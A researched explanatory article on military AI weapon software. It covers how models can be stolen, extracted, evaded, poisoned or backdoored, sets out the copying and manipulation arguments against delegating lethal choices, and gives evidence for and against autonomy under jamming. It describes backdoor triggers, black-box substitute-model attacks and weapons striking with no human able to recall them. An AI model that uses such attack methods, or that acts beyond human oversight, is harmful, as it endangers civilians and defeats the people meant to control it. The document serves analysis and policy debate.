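# Security risks of weapon software: theft, copying and manipulation of military AI systems

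## What weapon software consists of and how it can be attacked

Weapon software is the code, trained models and data that a drone, missile or gun uses to navigate, recognise objects and carry out attacks. Armed forces increasingly build it with machine learning, in which a program learns from examples. This gives an enemy more to steal and more ways to interfere. The enemy may copy the software, feed it misleading inputs, alter it before delivery, or take over the weapon that runs it.

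These risks matter most for autonomous weapons, which identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. States have not agreed on a definition, and Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* cites a 2019 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross that found no clear technical line between automated and autonomous systems. For security, the more useful concept is delegation, which means leaving the choice or engagement of a target to software, within limits that people have set. The damage that an attack on the software can do depends a good deal on how much a commander delegates to it.

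### One strike drone, from training to impact

The Molniya is a mass-produced Russian fixed-wing drone. In the summer of 2026, Ukrainian investigators examined the computer from one that had killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, along with computers from intact test drones. The New York Times published their findings, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* report them secondhand. The account comes from one side in the war, but it describes the parts in unusual detail, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its products.

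*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, divides an AI system into a training environment, where developers make the model, and an operation environment, where the model runs. An enemy can attack a drone's software in either.

Development starts with training data, which for a drone is mostly images with the relevant objects labelled. The Molniya's software had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks. An enemy who reads the training data learns which objects the weapon is meant to detect and what the data leaves out, perhaps snow or vehicles under netting. If the enemy can change the data, they can introduce errors into the model before the weapon is built.

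A neural network, the usual kind of model for recognising objects in images, passes an image through many layers of arithmetic. Numbers called model weights set how strongly each intermediate result counts in the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels people put on the training images. The weights are then stored in a file. Anyone who has that file and the code to run it has the model and can easily copy it. Changing numbers in the file changes what the drone recognises, without any edit to the surrounding program.

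The AI model in a weapon can be small. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a winter demonstration in which Scaleout Systems, a Swedish startup, ran a compact object-detection model on a board that hobbyists can buy. The company says the model processed 30 images a second while the drone flew at about 20 metres a second.

Before launch, the operators add mission data, which is specific to that flight. In the Molniya it included terrain images for navigating by camera, and investigators also found code listing the classes of object to attack. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose what to bomb but relied on a map that people had drawn. An adversary who reads the mission data learns the operators' plan. Changing the data may do more harm than changing the model, because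 it contains some of the limits that people set on a delegated attack. If someone moves a boundary on the map, a model that is working correctly will attack in the wrong place.

All of this needs an onboard computer. The Molniya used a Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars. An onboard model is stored and run on the weapon itself, while a cloud model runs in a data centre that the weapon reaches over a network. Drones of the kind used in Ukraine often have both, according to Transformer, with a small vision model aboard for split-second judgements and the rest in the cloud. An onboard model keeps working when the enemy jams the radio, but the enemy captures it along with every weapon that comes down intact. The Molniya's modules had no encryption, so the Ukrainians could read the maps and the target list. Anti-tamper protection would have made this harder. It consists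 of hardware and software measures that stop someone who holds a device from reading or altering its contents.

An enemy can attack a drone through its sensors without breaking into its software, because the enemy controls part of what the camera sees. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. An enemy can also interfere with satellite navigation from outside, because receivers depend on faint radio signals that a nearby transmitter can drown out or imitate.

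Most drones also have a datalink, the radio or satellite connection between a weapon and its operators. An enemy who can read it may see the drone's video or work out where the operators are. An enemy who can write to it may send false commands, and one who can do neither may still jam it. The Molniyas avoided these attacks because they had no datalink. The half-dozen or so aircraft in the group emitted no radio traffic, and investigators found no antennas for remote control. But without a datalink, operators also lose a way to check on the weapon. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Vignard asks how operators would know that a weapon out of contact was still working correctly and that nobody had compromised it.

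Software updates change a weapon after delivery. Scaleout's devices train on what they see and share the resulting changes to the model, a method called federated learning. In one of the company's tests, a node cut off from the network kept detecting objects and sent its backlog, including model updates, when the connection returned. An enemy who intercepts an update may learn what the model has just learned, and one who can forge an update may alter every weapon that accepts it. But a weapon that receives no updates is also a problem. Vignard doubts whether the owners of a long-loitering weapon with poor communications could patch a newly found flaw, recall the weapon or even shut it down.

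### Written code and trained weights

In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that the drone's software compares camera images with examples loaded beforehand, then adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly at the target. This is a nearly literal description of navigation by terrain images, but it simplifies target recognition by a neural network. The finished model contains only weights, not example images, so inspecting it is different from inspecting the code that controls the engines.

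People write ordinary code as instructions, such as "if the link drops, hold course for ten seconds." A reviewer can read that line and object to it, but this does not make ordinary code safe. Vignard recalls the Heartbleed bug, which was present in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anyone found it. Even so, the fault was visible in the code once somebody looked at the right lines.

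No one wrote the network's weights by hand, and no single weight stands for "propane tank". What the network has learned about propane tanks is spread over very many weights that also help it to recognise other things. Vignard wrote in 2017 that the path from input to output in such a network was too convoluted to trace back, and that no method existed to verify that the system would perform as its users asked. Research on explaining networks has advanced since then, but *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still describes malicious modifications to a model as difficult to detect (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

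A developer who keeps a trusted copy of the weights can easily detect later tampering by comparing that copy with the file on the drone. The comparison doesn't help if the attacker interfered during training, because the trusted copy is then corrupted too. Someone has to examine the model's behaviour or its weights instead, and faults are hard to find in either. Ordinary tests miss a fault that appears only under a rare condition the testers didn't think to include. Vassilev and colleagues list several methods for inspecting the weights, but most were designed for image classifiers and for triggers with a fixed pattern, and one requires training thousands of comparison models first. They also cite a result that planted behaviour is indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data unless the inspector makes some further assumption about the attack.

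The problem gets slightly worse once a system is in service. Machine-learning systems sometimes do odd things that turn out to be clever, as when the Go program AlphaGo played a move in 2016 that experts called non-human. Vignard argues that operators who get used to such surprises lose one way they might have noticed that something was wrong.

### The main kinds of attack

Vassilev and colleagues supply most of the standard terms. Their taxonomy covers attacks that exploit how models learn from data. It leaves conventional cyberattacks, including those on the computers that models run on, to other classifications, but an army has to worry about both kinds of attack.

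The simplest way to steal weapon software is to copy the files from a developer's network or a captured weapon. A thief can also copy a model indirectly through model extraction, which means giving the model many inputs and using its outputs to build a working copy. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have shown exact extraction to be impossible, so the thief aims for a model that performs about as well on the same task. Even this is computationally prohibitive in the general case, although researchers have done it with particular models, some by algebra and some by measuring a chip's electromagnetic emissions. Extraction makes most sense when the thief can query a model but can't access its files. Reading the file would be easier if the module were unencrypted, like the Molniya's.

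An evasion attack changes the input to a deployed model so that it gives a wrong answer. In the textbook version, the attacker takes an image x that the model f classifies correctly and looks for the smallest change δ such that f(x + δ) = t, where t is the wrong answer the attacker wants. The change can be too slight for a person to notice. Evasion is harder outdoors, where the change has to work at different distances and angles and in different light, but researchers have caused a road-sign classifier to make errors by putting black and white stickers on signs. Attackers can also evade a model without any mathematics. When researchers examined images that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had trouble classifying, they found that the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred them. The sheeting around the propane tanks is a similar trick.

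Poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from or relies on, so that it makes the errors the attacker wants. NIST uses the term only for attacks at the training stage, including direct changes to the model's weights, so its definition excludes the similar attack of falsifying a terrain map. Crude poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and routine accuracy checks usually reveal it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled them, and the finished model then put any image with that patch into the class they had chosen. The attacker must act twice, first to plant the behaviour and later to show the model the trigger. On a battlefield, the second step may be the easier one, since it could take no more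 than a marking on a vehicle.

To take control of a weapon, an attacker targets the systems around the model rather than the model's judgement, by sending false commands over the datalink or installing a malicious update. Such attacks mostly belong to conventional cybersecurity, which the NIST taxonomy excludes. Conventional cybersecurity overlaps with AI security in what Kiribuchi and colleagues call code injection, where the attacker hides executable instructions in a model file. They include it among their eleven types of attack and find no counterpart for it in the NIST taxonomy.

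Any of these attacks is more effective against weapons that run the same software, because they share its flaws. An army could limit the damage by using several different programs, but Vignard points out that uniform standards help weapons work together.

The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker knows. White-box attacks assume full knowledge of the model, including its design and training data. Vassilev and colleagues call this a very strong assumption and say that researchers make it mainly to test defences against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. But recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade an image classifier, and an attacker who cannot query the target at all can train a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and try that attack on the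 target. This often works because different models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes.

Many cases fall between these extremes. For example, the Ukrainians read the Molniya's target list but may not know how its developers trained it. The distinction also links theft to the other attacks, because an enemy who steals a model has full knowledge of it and can practise deceiving it in private for as long as the weapon stays in service unchanged.

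### How much the software decides

At the lowest degree of delegation, a decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets or actions, and a person decides. Vignard gives the example of Project Maven, a US military programme that picks out objects of interest from imagery. Corrupting such a system kills nobody unless a person accepts the false target. That person may have other information that contradicts it, or may be in too much of a hurry to check.

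At the next level of autonomy, a person picks the target and the weapon completes the attack. The Ukrainian Kolibri 10 drone works this way, according to its maker in UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*. Its module draws rectangles around possible targets on the pilot's screen. Once the pilot confirms the attack, the drone steers itself to the target, even if jamming cuts the link or satellite navigation fails. Russia's earlier AI-guided drones also generally waited for a pilot to confirm, according to Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* With such weapons, an attacker can make the software lose its target or switch to another only during the last stretch of flight, but if the link is down, the pilot cannot call off the drone.

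At the highest degree of autonomy, the weapon picks the target. In a demonstration with the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, Scaleout's drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest among the objects it had found, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The whole sequence took under 320 seconds and needed no communication. People had set the limits of the mission, and a pilot stood by to take over. The Molniya is harder to classify. Its operators chose the petrol station and its software chose what to hit there, so whether the weapon picked the target depends on whether the target was the station or the tank. US Directive 3000.09, as Transformer summarises it, distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons, prohibits neither, and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with both.

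If weapon software can strike without human involvement, a model that someone has fooled or altered can kill the wrong people before anyone notices the error. But the datalink that would let a person intervene can itself be jammed, and Vignard noted as early as 2017 that some people see this as an argument for more autonomy. People disagree about whether the weaknesses of weapon software count against letting a weapon finish an attack by itself or choose its own target.

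## The case against delegating lethal choices to software that can be stolen or altered

People who think these weaknesses count against delegation make two separate arguments. The copying argument is that software costs almost nothing to duplicate, so a state that builds autonomous weapons ends up arming others. The manipulation argument is that a person can refuse a strange order, while compromised software carries it out at machine speed in every weapon that runs it. The two arguments support different policies, and someone can accept one and reject the other.

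### The copying argument

The best-known warning about the spread of autonomous weapons is the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced at a conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the first signatories. They expect an arms race if one major military power pushes ahead. Every significant power could then mass-produce autonomous weapons because, unlike nuclear weapons, they don't need materials that are expensive and hard to get. The signatories call such weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and think terrorists, dictators and warlords will eventually have them too.

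The letter doesn't mention that code can be copied, so its comparison with rifles understates the risk, since a factory has to make each new rifle. Vignard asked in 2017 what proliferation means when anyone can replicate software countless times and send it anywhere in seconds. Arms control has traditionally restricted materials and equipment. Vignard, whose examples are mostly hacking tools, thinks control lists for software would be out of date before states agreed on them. Inspectors might find it nearly impossible to tell military code from civilian code, and neither states nor companies are likely to let them look. Governments have lost control of hacking tools before. Hackers stole and leaked EternalBlue, an exploit that a government agency had developed, and it was then used in the WannaCry ransomware of 2017.

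By 2022, commercial drones could already fly through dense obstacles and lock onto a particular person, and open-source AI running on light onboard processors made it possible to turn a camera quadcopter into an autonomous weapon. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, an article published that year for the World Economic Forum, Stuart Russell expects such software to spread worldwide once somebody adapts it for killing, because "there is no practical way to prevent the spread of this code."

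A few home-made autonomous weapons would not worry Russell much more than a few remotely piloted ones, which armed groups already use. He thinks the deaths in an attack on civilians might rise from tens to hundreds. Assassination could become a bigger problem, because a drone without a radio link gives defenders nothing to jam or trace. His main concern is large numbers. A small group can use only a few remotely piloted drones because they need pilots, but it could launch as many autonomous weapons as it could obtain. Companies were already flying more than 3,000 centrally controlled drones in displays. In 2022 full autonomy still needed a quadcopter about 50 centimetres across, but Russell expected special-purpose chips to allow weapons of a few centimetres, a million of which would fit in a shipping container. He puts the possible casualties from swarms at tens of thousands and eventually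 millions.

None of these writers sets out the whole argument in one place. Combined, their points run as follows:

1. Autonomous weapons need no scarce materials, so the hardest part to produce is the software.
2. Anyone who obtains the software can copy it at almost no cost, and nobody can practically stop the copies from spreading.
3. The copies work on hardware that armed groups and poorer states can get in quantity.
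4. The weapons need no pilots, so a small group can use a great many of them.
5. A state that develops autonomous weapons therefore ends by giving its enemies, and eventually terrorists, a means of killing on a large scale.

The case depends most on the factual premise that outsiders can get working weapon software and make use of the copy. The conclusion doesn't follow if armies can keep the files secret, or if a stolen model is of little use without the weapon and data it was made for.

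The home-made weapons Russell describes start from open-source civilian software, so they could appear even if no state ever built an autonomous weapon. He connects state programmes to the risk with a separate argument, that restricting civilian drones is pointless if armed groups can get finished weapons from a manufacturer. His example is the Kargu, a drone with a 1.1-kilogram warhead that the Turkish company STM announced in 2017 and advertised as having an "autonomous hit" capability. Russell cites the UN as reporting that Kargus reached non-state actors and were used in Libya in 2020 despite an arms embargo.

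Russell has given up on containing the code, so most of his proposals concern hardware. Makers of civilian drones would check who their customers are and build in geographic limits and kill switches, and governments would watch for anyone stockpiling parts. He compares this with the rules on how much uranium a person may buy. He also wants manufacturers of remotely piloted weapons to leave out any connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit, so that nobody can make the weapon autonomous by changing its software. The copying argument therefore also applies to weapons that wait for a person's approval, because if the approval is only a step in the program, anyone who copies the program can delete it.

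The scope of the argument also depends on which weapons spread. The Geneva Academy (2024), introducing a research brief by Leif Monnett, criticizes international forums for neglecting proliferation even though talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014. The 2015 signatories expected these weapons to become ubiquitous. Monnett examines which kinds spread, how fast, how far and to whom, including both states and armed groups. The answers might be very different for a simple attack drone and a coordinated swarm.

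### The manipulation argument

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, gives the fullest version of this argument. He assumes that an autonomous weapon works lawfully in most conditions, and he allows that it may fail less often than a weapon under human control. But he is concerned about how much damage a failing weapon could do before a person corrects it, which he calls its damage potential. Damage potential rises with the size of the warhead, the amount of ammunition, the weapon's range and speed, and the time it takes someone to step in.

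To show the effect of autonomy, Scharre compares four weapons that hunt enemy radars. He supposes that all four have the same sensor, the same targeting algorithm and the same fault, which causes them to mistake friendly or civilian objects for radars.

| Weapon | How it finds a target | What the fault can do before someone steps in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HARM homing missile | A person launches it at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes | Hit one wrong target in a small area, after which the crew can stop launching |
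| Harpy loitering munition | It searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours | Hit one wrong target per munition, and the crew may be unable to recall those already in the air |
| Radar-hunting drone with human approval (hypothetical) | It searches a wide area and sends each target to a person | Send one missile astray, after which the person can withhold approval |
| Radar-hunting drone without approval (hypothetical) | It searches a wide area and fires by itself | Hit wrong targets until the missiles run out, perhaps across thousands of miles |

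An enemy can get the same result by causing the fault on purpose. Scharre lists hacking, spoofing (sending false data) and what he calls behavioural hacking, in which the enemy exploits a system's predictable habits without breaking into it. His example from finance is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly a tenth of its value in minutes. US prosecutors later charged a London trader with market manipulation, which Scharre treats as one of several possible causes. He notes that regulators could respond by adding circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. War has no regulator, so an army has to supply its own circuit breaker, and he thinks a person who approves each attack serves as one.

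The argument also depends on people's ability to weigh an instruction against the wider situation, which Scharre argues autonomous systems lack. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces will probably take it for an enemy trick, and one who receives the coordinates of their own base will suspect a mistake. Scharre's best-known example involves no tampering. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

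One person's error can kill many, but people also differ from one another, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once. Weapons with identical software lack this variety, and Scharre warns of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of them attack their own side.

Scharre thinks human operators can stop a weapon from repeating an error, though he doesn't claim they would prevent the first one. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries with human operators shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, in two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign. After the Tornado loss, Army investigators criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". In the F-18 case, the operator brought the battery to a ready state while it was in an automatic firing mode, apparently without realising that it would then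 fire. But the crews could halt the batteries once something had plainly gone wrong. Scharre thinks a Patriot with nobody to stop it could have shot down many more friendly aircraft, since the conditions behind the Tornado loss were likely to recur.

In numbered form, the manipulation argument is:

1. An enemy can find a way to alter, deceive or command a weapon's software.
2. Weapons that run the same software have the same weakness, so a method that works on one works on many.
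3. A person can recognise and refuse an order or target that makes no sense, and the software cannot.
4. If nobody has to approve each attack, the weapons can hit many wrong targets before anyone stops them.
5. Delegation therefore increases the worst harm that a single successful attack can do, even if it makes ordinary errors rarer.

This argument holds only if an enemy can in practice make many weapons fail in the same way before their operators notice, and if the person who gives approval exercises judgement. Scharre accepts that such judgement takes training and a culture of responsibility, and that without them the army has a human in the loop "in name only".

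Removing a weapon's datalink to protect it from hackers closes one way in, but malware can still enter during maintenance or from a USB drive, and the operators lose any means of taking back control. Scharre calls removing the link "a strange choice" and expects it to make a break-in somewhat less likely but the possible consequences far worse.

### What autonomy adds to the weaknesses of other weapons

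Crewed aircraft and remotely piloted drones also contain software that an enemy can tamper with, so only the extra risk from autonomy counts against delegation. Vignard separates vulnerabilities that conventional weapons already have from those that are unique to autonomous weapons or especially serious in them.

Existing weapons already have many security problems. After a review in 2014, the Pentagon's director of operational testing concluded that nearly all the US weapon systems his office had tested were significantly vulnerable to cyberattack. Conventional weapons also depend on communications that an enemy can jam and electronics that an electromagnetic pulse can disable. They contain commercial components not designed for military security, and a supplier may have introduced a weakness in one of these by accident or deliberately. Weapons of the same class have long run the same code,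 so they share its flaws. Vignard argues that autonomy can make these problems worse. A flaw may go unnoticed for longer when operators are further from the weapon and less involved with it.

Operators can't easily check on a weapon that is out of contact, neural networks are opaque and sometimes behave unexpectedly, and learning systems are vulnerable to poisoning and evasion attacks. Vignard adds that long missions give an enemy more time to look for a flaw and exploit it unobserved.

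Most of these items affect the person more than the machine. Vignard is concerned that designers may remove people as a backup safety feature, either because events move too quickly for them or because they can't understand what the system is doing. Scharre's argument depends on that backup existing. It also implies that a weapon with a human supervisor can still have much of the weakness if the supervisor has no time to act or can't tell that action is necessary.

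A single successful manipulation could take a whole fleet of autonomous weapons out of a war. Vignard imagines an enemy turning an autonomous weapon on civilians, critical infrastructure or the army that launched it. Commanders might then ground every weapon of that class while investigators worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, human error or sabotage.

### Banning the weapons or keeping human approval

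The copying argument most naturally supports a ban. If the software is dangerous because it exists, a state can't remove the danger by supervising its own weapons carefully. The 2015 signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which would still allow defensive systems and drones whose operators make all the targeting decisions. Russell wants a treaty against developing, manufacturing, deploying or using lethal autonomous weapons. Including development fits his view that nobody can contain the code once it exists.

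Recent campaign material makes much the same case. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, a newsletter article from late 2025, warns that the low cost and versatility of drones make it likelier that terrorists will get them, though its discussion of proliferation doesn't argue for a ban. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, an undated campaign page that was online in July 2026, puts more weight on scale. It points out that an army that buys twice as many guns must also recruit twice as many soldiers to fire them, whereas one person could activate a swarm of hundreds or thousands of autonomous weapons. For this reason, it describes the threat as one of mass destruction. The page doesn't mention hacking, so its case depends on the weapons spreading rather than on an enemy altering them.

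The manipulation argument supports something narrower than a general ban, which Scharre does not call for. He wants a person to approve attacks wherever communications allow it, and he asks states to agree on common rules. He accepts the automated defences against rockets and missiles that at least 30 countries have, because incoming fire can be too fast for people to respond to and the operators are close enough to switch the system off by hand. He would also consider letting a drone that has lost contact defend itself with limited force. General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US military, took a similar position in July 2017 on whether to remove people from decisions to kill: "I am an advocate of keeping that restriction" (quoted in slides by Scharre, 2018).

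Some supporters of a ban also use the manipulation argument. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* warns that weapons could kill their own side faster than people can intervene, and notes that this danger gives armed forces their own reason to keep a human fail-safe.

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) also want people to stay in charge, but mainly because they worry that a system could depart from the goal people gave it, which could happen without any enemy interference. They distinguish three levels of autonomy, and for AI in general they object to the highest, at which a system develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They are stricter about weapons: they argue that a lethal weapon that only adapts to changes in its environment is enough to threaten humanity's existence if nobody responsible oversees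 it. They endorse a standard of meaningful human control under which people keep the power to suspend an attack, and this control would also help against a hacked weapon. They reject any end date for this oversight, since some of their arguments would apply however far the technology advanced.

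## The case for delegating despite the security risk

Supporters of delegation can accept that weapon software is open to enemy attack. Some argue that the datalink, which can be jammed, is the part an enemy attacks most often, so a weapon that can finish its attack without one is less vulnerable overall. Others argue that armies have always used equipment an enemy could defeat, and have coped by noticing the defeat quickly and replacing what failed.

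### The jamming argument

If a jammer breaks the link to a remotely flown drone before impact, the drone usually misses. A drone with onboard guidance, such as the Kolibri 10, can still finish the attack if the pilot has already marked a target. If it also stops transmitting and ignores incoming signals, the enemy can't intercept its video or steer it with false commands.

In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), former Ukrainian government adviser Kateryna Bondar estimates that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engaged a target from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes her explaining that the drones no longer needed constant manual control or stable communications. Citing the CSIS research,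 The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that one or two drones are now often enough for a target that used to take eight or nine. One company sells a navigation module for $50 to $100.

These figures are roughly consistent with each other. If each drone hits with probability p, independently of the others, a crew needs 1/p drones per hit on average, which is between five and ten at the old rate and fewer than two at the new one. Some of the gain would also remain under heavy interference. If 75 percent of guided drones hit and only 15 percent of unguided ones do, an enemy would have to prevent four in five of the guided drones' hits to eliminate the advantage. This calculation counts only hits and misses, though, and leaves out the harm from hitting the wrong target.

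The hit rates come from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military personnel and manufacturers, and manufacturers have an interest in reporting high ones. No one tested the same crews on the same missions with and without guidance. The software also makes up for pilots' lack of skill, so an unknown part of the gain is unrelated to jamming. Bondar notes that precision is not very high, and that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target. AI-enhanced drones were also rare at first. Ukraine bought 10,000 of them in 2024, when it produced about two million drones.

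Ukraine has since expanded its use of AI-guided drones. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports the defence ministry's claim that AI-guided strikes increased tenfold in 2026. The ministry also described large trials in which each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. Flying piloted drones over the same course under jamming would give a much better comparison with AI-guided drones than interviews can.

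Armies can also avoid jamming without delegating anything. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and gives a jammer no signal to disrupt. *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these now make up 70 percent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes how both sides turned to fibre-optic drones after they had trouble with machine learning at the front in 2024 and early 2025. Russia's Lancet-3 drones, for example, reportedly had glitches in their automatic lock-on. Jamming is therefore not always a reason to remove the pilot, though cables are less useful for long-range strikes because the drone can fly no further than the cable reaches.

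Bondar's figures also provide little evidence about letting a weapon choose its target, because in the guidance she studied, the operator picks the target and the software completes the approach. The Decoder reports that CSIS found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that independently located, selected and engaged targets. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, of Ukraine's 21st Separate Unmanned Systems Battalion, describes a similar division of work in RBC-Ukraine's *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор"*. The drone locks on and tracks the target over the last few metres, which makes the pilot's job easier, but a person gives the order to strike.

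Supporters of delegating the choice as well have to show that the link will fail before the operator can see a target. This is plausible for a drone that flies far behind the front. An expert interviewed by UNN expects operators to guide such weapons to the right area and let them search from there. It is less plausible at short range, and better software may make it less plausible still. CSIS found that the range of automatic target recognition had increased from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two in the best conditions. A pilot who can mark a target from further away can hand over control earlier, perhaps before the drone reaches the worst of the jamming.

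Some supporters want to delegate more to weapon software despite the security risk. Mykhailo Fedorov was Ukraine's defence minister for six months, until President Zelensky dismissed him in July 2026. In an interview summarised in Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones*, he said that robots and drones should fight wherever possible to save soldiers' lives, and he predicted that autonomous drones would eventually fight each other. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt, whose companies supply drones to Ukraine, imagines one layer of drones for surveillance and another for bombing. According to Transformer, he thinks this would make it essentially impossible to invade a country by land. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, agrees that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence, but he thinks the most advanced AI models are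 not yet reliable enough to power them.

### Two reports of attacks without a link

In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test in which ten quadcopters attacked Russian troops without a human in the loop. Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) places the attack near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The drones flew three to five kilometres to the front in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. "There is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

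The evidence for this is thin. Kokhanovskyy supplied technology for the test but did not oversee it, and no recording shows the drones attacking, according to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*. Pilots later flew other drones over the area, found what Kokhanovskyy called "a couple of soldiers, one truck", and concluded from this that the autonomous drones had worked. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and its rules forbid using AI in the final stage of an attack.

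Even if the account is accurate, it doesn't show that the drones were good at their task. Two dead soldiers and a truck would be a modest result for ten drones, well below the hit rates CSIS gives for guided ones, but nobody has said how many targets there were or how many of the drones attacked. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* notes that it is unclear how the drones compared with human pilots.

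Kokhanovskyy says the method never went into wider use. RBC-Ukraine attributes this mainly to the legal ban, but also mentions the risk of hitting friendly forces or civilians and the very complicated planning required. One academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the test must have shown humans to be more effective. Kokhanovskyy now runs a different company, Aero Center, which is building an air-defence battery of 64 interceptor drones. Two people would run the battery, and one would give the final order to destroy each target. The design suggests that an army can save most of the labour of piloting and keep human approval of each strike, at least when the communications link is good enough to carry the order.

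The evidence is better for the Molniya strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, because investigators could examine recovered computers and their code. Tom's Hardware reports that Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, concluded that "machines are making decisions to strike." Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that the Nvidia computer is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets.

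Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the newspaper's article, so readers have to rely on the Ukrainian investigators for what was inside it. The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering by radio, but they don't show what the software was doing. The investigators relied on the code for that.

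The drone also never reached its intended target. It failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. A navigation failure therefore seems to have caused the deaths, and there is no sign that anyone tampered with the software or that it mistook people for propane tanks.

The attack matters to the jamming argument because the drones reached the city with no link for its defenders to attack. The defenders now also have roughly 240 miles of anti-drone netting, which, like the plastic sheeting around the propane tanks, can work against a drone that doesn't rely on radio.

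### Whether anyone can call the weapon back

Scharre objected that removing the link leaves operators no way to take back control. The expert interviewed by UNN thinks the danger from errors seriously limits how far armies can take autonomy. He gives the example of a drone that has to fly 200 kilometres by itself. An error on the way could endanger friendly forces or civilians. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej calls for reliable ways to intervene and deactivate a weapon whose behaviour changes. A weapon with no link may also leave no video or operator logs, which would make it harder to check whether an attack was lawful, according to Small Wars Journal.

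A supporter of delegation can reply that the enemy often jams the link to a remotely flown drone, and its operator then can't call it back either. Armies also accept many weapons that nobody can recall, including artillery shells and most unguided rockets. These are acceptable because a person aims them at a known place and they arrive soon afterwards.

That reply works well for a drone that flies the last kilometre alone. At 20 metres a second, the speed of the Swedish drone in Scaleout's demonstration, it is out of contact for 50 seconds. A 200-kilometre flight at the same speed takes nearly three hours, during which civilians can move into the target area or a unit can advance into it. A jammed drone also fails differently from an autonomous one. When a remotely flown drone loses its link, it usually misses or crashes, which wastes the drone and is only sometimes dangerous. An autonomous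 drone carries on with the attack even if there is no longer a good reason for it. The jamming argument is therefore much stronger for a short attack on a target that a person has seen than for a long search.

### The adaptation argument

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, compares military AI with electronic warfare in the Second World War. According to the paper, the Allies and the Axis kept developing radio and radar systems and devices to counter them. Each side fielded equipment knowing that the other might defeat it. The advantage went to the side that was faster at recognising that a system had been beaten, withdrawing it and issuing a new one.

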